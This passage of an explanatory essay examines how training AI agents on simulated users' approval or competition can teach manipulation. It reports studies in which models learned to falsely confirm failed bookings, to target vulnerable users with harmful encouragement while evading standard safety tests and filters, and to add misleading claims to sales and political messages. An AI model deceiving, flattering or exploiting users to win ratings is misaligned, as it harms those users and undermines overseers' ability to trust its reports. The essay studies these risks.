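Each order that moves costs the seller $10, so the rule is worse than no discounts once more than 50 orders move. The error bound for a wrong simulator does not account for this, because it assumes that the way real people react stays the same whichever policy the agent follows. The simulator correctly predicted how people react to surprise discounts, but the rule made the discounts predictable.

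Retraining the simulator on the latest data can make its predictions worse. The new records show 60 orders in a normal month and 230 in a discount month, so a simulator that ignores customers waiting for discounts will predict that a discount nearly quadruples sales. If the seller then allowed a discount every month, the simulator would forecast a quarterly profit of 3 × 230 × $30 = $20,700. But the same customers would place only 350 orders that quarter, for a profit of $10,500.

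The staff at Anthropic also changed their behaviour as they got to know Claudius. They pressed it less for discounts in phase two, which Anthropic says is largely because they had moved on to other tricks. A simulator built from the first month's messages would have overestimated how often staff later asked for discount codes, and it would have left out the onion contracts.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and can do, and work out their reactions from that. In the example, a customer saves $10 by waiting, so they will delay an order if waiting costs them less than that. If the seller had known which parts its customers needed urgently, it could have predicted the delays before offering a regular discount. A rough estimate of the cost of waiting would have been enough, even though Armstrong and Mindermann proved that motives are hard to infer from behaviour.

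This is harder with a single large customer. A purchasing manager who knows that the agent learns from her orders can hold some of them back to teach it that she buys only at a discount, even if each delay costs her more than $10. Small customers have no reason to do this, because one order barely affects what the agent learns. A company that places most of the orders may gain more from a permanent discount than it loses from a few late deliveries.

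## When practice on simulated people teaches manipulation

A selling agent can use what it knows about a purchasing manager to sell her things she doesn't need, just as she can use what she knows about the agent to get a permanent discount. Suppose the agent knows that she worries about her annual review. It could offer her a contract with modest, safe savings, or one that looks good in this year's review but costs her company money afterwards.

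| Offer | Chance she signs | Seller's profit if she signs | Her company's gain if she signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract, mentioning only this year's savings | 70% | $10,000 | −$6,000 |
| One-year contract, with the risks explained | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 |

On average, the first offer earns the seller $7,000 and costs the manager's company $4,200, while the second earns the seller $3,000 and her company $1,800. If the agent's reward is the seller's profit, it makes the first offer. If the reward is that profit plus *w* times the customer's gain, it makes the second offer only when

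3,000 + 1,800*w* > 7,000 − 4,200*w*,

or *w* > 2/3. The agent's predictions about the manager are the same in both cases. A better simulator would improve those predictions, and so make the agent better at earning either reward, but it wouldn't add the customer's interests to a reward that leaves them out.

### Training on users' approval

Letting the customer rate the agent seems to solve this problem, because the reward then comes from her. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models using simulated users' approval as the reward. Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

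| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage it |
| Booking | A reservation, although the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
| Personal advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To make the harmful choice more likely |
| Politics | Answers to political questions | To agree with the user, however extreme their view |

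The researchers had another language model write 128,000 opening situations. After the model being trained replied, a language model playing the user estimated how that user would rate the reply. In two of the settings, the simulated user also wrote another message. Conversations with especially good ratings counted as a thumbs-up, and those with especially bad ones as a thumbs-down. After training on these labels, the updated model held the next round of conversations.

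Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Before training, the model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

The booking setting is the most worrying for ordinary businesses, because it doesn't depend on gullible users. The user can't see that the tool has failed, so a false confirmation gets a better rating than an honest error message. A selling agent rewarded for good ratings would have the same reason to tell the manager that a late delivery is on schedule.

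### Why two per cent of users is enough

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user in a therapy-style conversation would reward harmful encouragement, so they split the simulated users into a vulnerable group that rewarded it and a larger group that preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving well with the rest.

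Even such a small group matters because a model can treat its members differently from other users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply raises their ratings by one point but lowers anyone else's by one point. A model that gave everyone this reply would lose 0.96 points per user on average. A model that gave it only to vulnerable users would gain 0.02 points per user on average, and training would not discourage this because other users' ratings would not fall.

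With imperfect recognition, the result depends on how many other users the model mistakes for vulnerable ones. If it recognises 90% of vulnerable users and wrongly picks out 1% of the others, it gains

0.02 × 0.9 − 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.008 points per user.

If the model wrongly picks out 5% of the others, it loses 0.031 points. It therefore gains points by targeting a rare group only if it can recognise the group's members quite precisely.

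In the main experiments, the model could easily recognise vulnerable users because it received a description of each user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A critic on LessWrong called the paper's title exaggerated for this reason. Micah Carroll, who had also led the Overcooked study, replied there that the descriptions were a poor design choice but denied that they told the model whom to manipulate. He argued that a model with safety training is at first more careful with someone it believes to be gullible. Further experiments suggested that models could identify vulnerable users without being told who they were, and even learned slightly faster that way. Carroll agreed that researchers still had to test whether a model could identify them over several turns of conversation, though he expected that it could.

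Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

### Safeguards that backfired

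Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. The model still learned most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so the safeguard could have led a developer to think a harmful model was safe.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful conversations and remove them before training. In three versions, they gave it general instructions, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

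In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter recognised most harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases left after filtering.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to think before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, although its training had not included any written reasoning. They warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

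### Competing for simulated audiences

Training a model to compete for an audience can create the same problem as training it on approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to win customers, voters and readers from a competitor. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

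For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions, so it practised explaining their choices.

The table shows the results of text feedback. GPT-4o judged whether a message contained misleading content. For sales, this meant unfair or deceptive claims, and for the other two tasks it meant figures that weren't in the source.

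| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's posts, where the number of misleading posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which El and Zou report as a 188.6% increase. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

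Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For Llama's sales pitches in the table, the increase of 0.3 percentage points is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches.

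The simulated audience affected which harms appeared. El and Zou gave its members short biographies, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they instead described people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, populism and deceptive sales claims still increased, but invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A developer who tested with only one kind of simulated audience could therefore miss harms that training with another would produce.

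### Would the tactics work on real people?

El and Zou tested part of this question by showing real people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama model and one by the model trained with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers.

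The skill of writing attractive pitches therefore transferred, but the test doesn't show that deception made them attractive. At the rate in the table, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. Even if everyone had preferred those, they would explain only about 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split. The rest of its lead must have come from something other than deception.

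El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage models from inventing claims, because they can draw on outside knowledge. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so a false detail counted against a pitch only if it sounded wrong. Real shoppers can return a product that doesn't match its description, but a reward based on the first purchase would still count the sale.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which they say would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They call the personal-advice setting unrealistic and don't claim that their simulated ratings represent users in general. They argue that the ratings are plausible for a small minority of users, and the 2% result suggests that a small minority is enough to teach manipulation. But this requires both that such users exist and that the model can recognise them.

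When a critic suggested calling the work a toy demonstration, Micah Carroll answered that it was much more realistic than earlier demonstrations in simple grid worlds. The critic also pointed to an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models tampered with their own reward in only 7 of 36,000 cases. Carroll guessed that tampering had been harder for those models to discover, whereas in his experiments every slightly more agreeable reply earned a slightly better rating. If he is right, manipulation is most likely to develop where training can reach it in small steps.

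Williams and colleagues cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues, where training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. Carroll later asked in a co-written post whether that study's evidence is valid, so the support it provides is uncertain. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but doesn't establish that the training caused those cases.

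### Persuasion without simulated practice

If AI systems need practice with people to become persuasive, and such practice is scarce, manipulation should remain a limited danger for some time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a preprint on AI systems and debate champions, tests this view. In the study, AI systems and several groups of people tried to change listeners' opinions on British policy questions through typed conversations.

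| Persuaders | Experience of persuasion | Change in listeners' agreement, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None required | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | Nearly nine years of competition on average | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 25 practice conversations in total | 9.7 |
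| AI systems | Instructions only | About 13 |

The changes are relative to a chat about something non-political. The AI systems were general models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them to persuade by providing information. The researchers describe no additional training for persuasion and no simulated listeners. The companies may have used simulated feedback when they trained the models, so the study can't rule out that simulation contributed. But it shows that special practice on simulated listeners wasn't necessary.

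Practice didn't help the people much either. The canvassers had held thousands of real conversations and still did slightly worse than the debaters. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, but their results didn't improve significantly.

The instruction to provide information came from an earlier study of real conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which also trained models to persuade. One method had models imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment. Another used 56,283 further conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict, at each turn, how much the listener's belief would change. This predictor is a simple simulated listener built from real reactions. The study found that training for persuasion could make models substantially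 more persuasive.

Such data also costs less than the argument about scarce practice assumes. Listeners in the 2026 experiments were paid £12 an hour and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so the listeners' time for 56,283 conversations would cost about £158,000. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their own transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

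The results also suggest that real listeners would do little to discourage false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion, and listeners who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers did not vary accuracy on purpose, so these associations may not be causal. If they are, an agent rewarded only for persuasion would gain little from checking its facts, whether it trains on simulated listeners or real ones.

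In a separate experiment, an AI system and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. So the AI system was better than the canvassers at changing what people did as well as their opinions, although the sums were small.

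When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. An agent that earned its reward at the end of each conversation would learn nothing from this decline or from a customer's later regret.

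The conversations were between strangers, and the listeners had volunteered for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. A lack of practice may still limit an agent that deals with the same manager for years, but it evidently doesn't keep AI systems from being persuasive in a single conversation.

### Does exploitation need a realistic simulator?

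An assistant trained on unrealistic users may become more willing to deceive real people without becoming more helpful to them. Training a model to help depends on an accurate simulator, because help has to suit the person who receives it, but a model can learn to deceive in any simulation that rewards deception more than honesty. For example, if simulated shoppers reward a model for false claims about a product, it may make the same kind of claims to real shoppers, however unrealistic the simulated ones were.

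There is some evidence for this asymmetry. Suh and colleagues found that practice with a basic role-playing simulator didn't make an assistant noticeably better for real people. Williams and colleagues found that practice with similarly crude simulated users taught a model harmful behaviour that consistently carried over to new topics and often to other settings. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to please one kind of simulated user. But those settings were simulated too, so this doesn't show that the behaviour would carry over to real people.

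Other results don't fit so well. El and Zou's simulated customers were hardly realistic, yet training on them produced pitches that real people preferred. Describing the audience differently also removed some of the harmful effects, so a tendency to mislead can be as dependent on details of the simulation as helpfulness is. Training an agent to persuade simulated people doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. In the *MIMESIS* experiments, an agent trained with GPT-5.5 became worse at persuading other simulated users.

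Making the simulator more realistic wouldn't remove the danger. A realistic simulated traveller couldn't see that the booking tool had failed either, and might still give a false confirmation a good rating. Simulated users also tend to rate assistants too generously, but correcting this wouldn't help if the traveller still gave the rating before learning that the booking had failed. The reward has to include whether the booking was made, which a program can check even when the user can't.

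These studies measured help and exploitation separately, in different models with different tasks and rewards, and this is the main gap in the evidence. Researchers could measure both by training copies of one assistant with simulators that range from crude to realistic, then having real people use each copy to make bookings that sometimes fail. The bookings could be fictitious, so researchers wouldn't need to recruit vulnerable people or let anyone lose money. If the asymmetry is real, the copies trained with crude simulators would be no more useful than the untrained assistant but would hide failed bookings more often.
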